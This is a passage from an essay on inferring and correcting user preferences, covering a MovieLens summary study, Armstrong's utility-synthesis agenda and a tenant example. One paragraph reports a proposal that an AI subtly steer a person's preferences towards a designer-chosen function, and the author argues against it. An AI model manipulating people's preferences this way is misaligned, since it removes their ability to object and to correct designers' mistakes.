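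Users who made changes deleted or completely rewrote more than half of the summaries of their dislikes, but kept nearly two-thirds of the sentences about films they had long enjoyed. One user's summary included the claim that they disliked films with strong female characters, such as those played by Sarah Michelle Gellar. The user replaced this with "Reality TV is garbage".

Yet when three researchers compared 100 sets of summaries with the film topics behind them, they judged 98% to be factually consistent. The errors must mostly have come from earlier steps, when the software inferred from low ratings for a group of films that the user disliked whatever the films had in common. One user explained that they watched films with other people and rated them afterwards, so the ratings didn't reflect their own taste, a problem that comparing the summary with the ratings couldn't have revealed.

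The other 1,559 people were not necessarily satisfied with their summaries. The researchers describe them as having read and reflected on the summaries, but the group includes every eligible visitor who made no edit, and some probably never looked because opening the page was voluntary. Edits became less common after the second week. Sun and colleagues interpret this as the summaries converging with people's own views, but people may equally have lost interest.

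Editing may still have helped people think about their tastes. Four participants described their taste in writing before and after the trial, and the later descriptions tended to be more specific. Users who edited their summaries also re-rated more films, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier activity. But there was no control group, and people who are already reconsidering their tastes are more likely to both edit and re-rate. The edits didn't affect recommendations, so the study can't show whether they accurately predicted what people would enjoy.

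Sun and colleagues argue that a wrong summary can be useful if it prompts the user to say something better. That is plausible for the person who wrote about reality TV, but it is a poor argument for tolerating errors in general, because people readily accept false statements about themselves. The 26 people who answered the follow-up survey thought the summaries had only limited value for understanding their preferences, and some dismissed them outright.

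### Constructing a utility function instead of discovering one

If preferences depend on the question and change when people reflect on them, a designer may have to decide how to combine them. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the proof that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences, has proposed a research agenda on that basis. He wants to construct an adequate utility function for a person without assuming that a true one exists.

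Armstrong starts from partial preferences, such as wishing to be rich instead of poor, which compare two situations that differ in only one way. He locates these preferences in the person's mental models of the world, not in their behaviour, which he acknowledges is an assumption the designer chooses to make. To find preferences that the person isn't currently thinking about, he would ask short hypothetical questions, because long conversations could create the preferences they were meant to uncover.

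The next step is to generalise the partial preferences, put them on a common scale and add them up. Preferences about one's own preferences can change the weights. Suppose the tenant gives a weight of 3 to a quiet street and 2 to living near friends, but also wishes they were more sociable. If that wish moves one point from quiet to friends, the function will favour the noisy flat near friends, though the tenant would currently choose the quiet one.

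In the discussion of the agenda, one commenter argued that once designers have chosen a method and a way of modelling the person, no "actual preferences" remain to check the result against. Armstrong agreed that this was one reason he wrote of synthesising the function. He would still check the function for disastrous consequences, including by standards that the method had failed to capture. In this view, the tenant's objection to a profile is closer to refusing to sign a draft than to reporting a measurement error.

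Armstrong worries that people would refuse every draft. He thinks we tend to reject values because someone has imposed them on us, so if a machine told a person what they really want, they would almost inevitably say no. It might help if the software built a first version and refined it with the person, which would give them a reason to accept the result as their own.

Armstrong then makes the more troubling suggestion that designers who were confident the function was safe might want the AI to steer the person's preferences subtly towards it. When a commenter asks why anyone would want that, Armstrong replies that people's preferences are inconsistent, and that people would insist their true preferences differed subtly from whatever the machine proposed. The commenter asks why the person shouldn't be free to change the function, since they might learn from experience that changing it on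 a whim didn't serve them well. The commenter adds that if the person discovered that the AI was manipulating them, they could rebel more and trust it less.

The commenter has the better argument. Designers could be confident but wrong, and the person's refusal might be the only sign of their mistake. Steering the person would replace that sign with an acceptance that the software itself had produced. It would also conflict with Armstrong's effort, earlier in the agenda, to stop the questioner from influencing the answers.

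The experiments also give reason to doubt that the problem is general. Two-thirds of participants in the food-donation study chose a model that software had learned from their answers, and most voters in the Swedish study accepted a false summary of their politics. Some MovieLens users reacted as Armstrong expects, but designers have at least as much reason to worry about people who agree too easily.

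### When is a correction evidence, and when is it an instruction?

A tenant's correction can be a statement about the past, a theory about their own preferences or a decision about what the software should do. People are more reliable about some of these than others, and reliability doesn't always matter.

| What the tenant says | Effect on predictions | Effect on what the agent does |
|---|---|---|
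| "My partner chose those flats" | Give those choices less weight | Follows from the new predictions |
| "I don't care about balconies" | Lower the weight, then test it with new choices | Stop paying extra for balconies |
| "Never rent me a ground-floor flat" | Little or none | Obey |

The tenant's remark about their partner is evidence about where the data came from. It deserves a lot of weight because the tenant knows this and the software doesn't. The same was true of the MovieLens user's explanation about watching films with other people. The remark is still a factual claim, and the tenant could misremember which flats their partner chose.

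The ban on ground-floor flats is an instruction, and the software should obey it even if the tenant has happily rented such flats before. Past choices can make the instruction surprising but not invalid. The shelter director's decision to be represented by his rules is an instruction too. The learned model was the better choice for predicting his next answer, but he was deciding how an algorithm should act for him.

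The tenant's sentence about balconies is both a theory about their own choices and a wish about how an agent spends their money. The theory may be wrong, so the software should combine it with the other evidence, but the wish should take effect at once. The software can do both by keeping two balcony weights. It might still predict with 0.2, as in the earlier calculation, while the agent acts on 0. With a single weight, it would have to either ignore part of the evidence or spend €20 a month on something the tenant has said they don't want.

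This authority covers only the tenant's own affairs, and many decisions also affect other people. In the food-donation study, each participant controlled their own model, but that model was only one input to the final ranking. Nearly all participants thought some groups should have more influence than others, and on average they gave the charity's staff 46% of the votes and donors 11%.

Silence or passive agreement gives an agent even less authority to act. A tenant who scrolls past "a balcony is worth €250 a month to you" has not authorised the agent to spend that much. Before a costly or irreversible step, the agent should ask about the step itself, such as whether to take flat B, which has a balcony, at €1,000 or a similar flat without one at €900. The tenant can understand that question more easily than a weight, and can decide between the flats without a settled view of what balconies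 are worth.

The same approach works when a correction and later behaviour conflict. If the tenant has set balconies to zero but keeps paying extra for flats that have one, the software can point this out and ask whether it should still ignore balconies. Asking why the tenant chose those flats would be less useful, since participants in the moral survey readily explained opinions they had never expressed.
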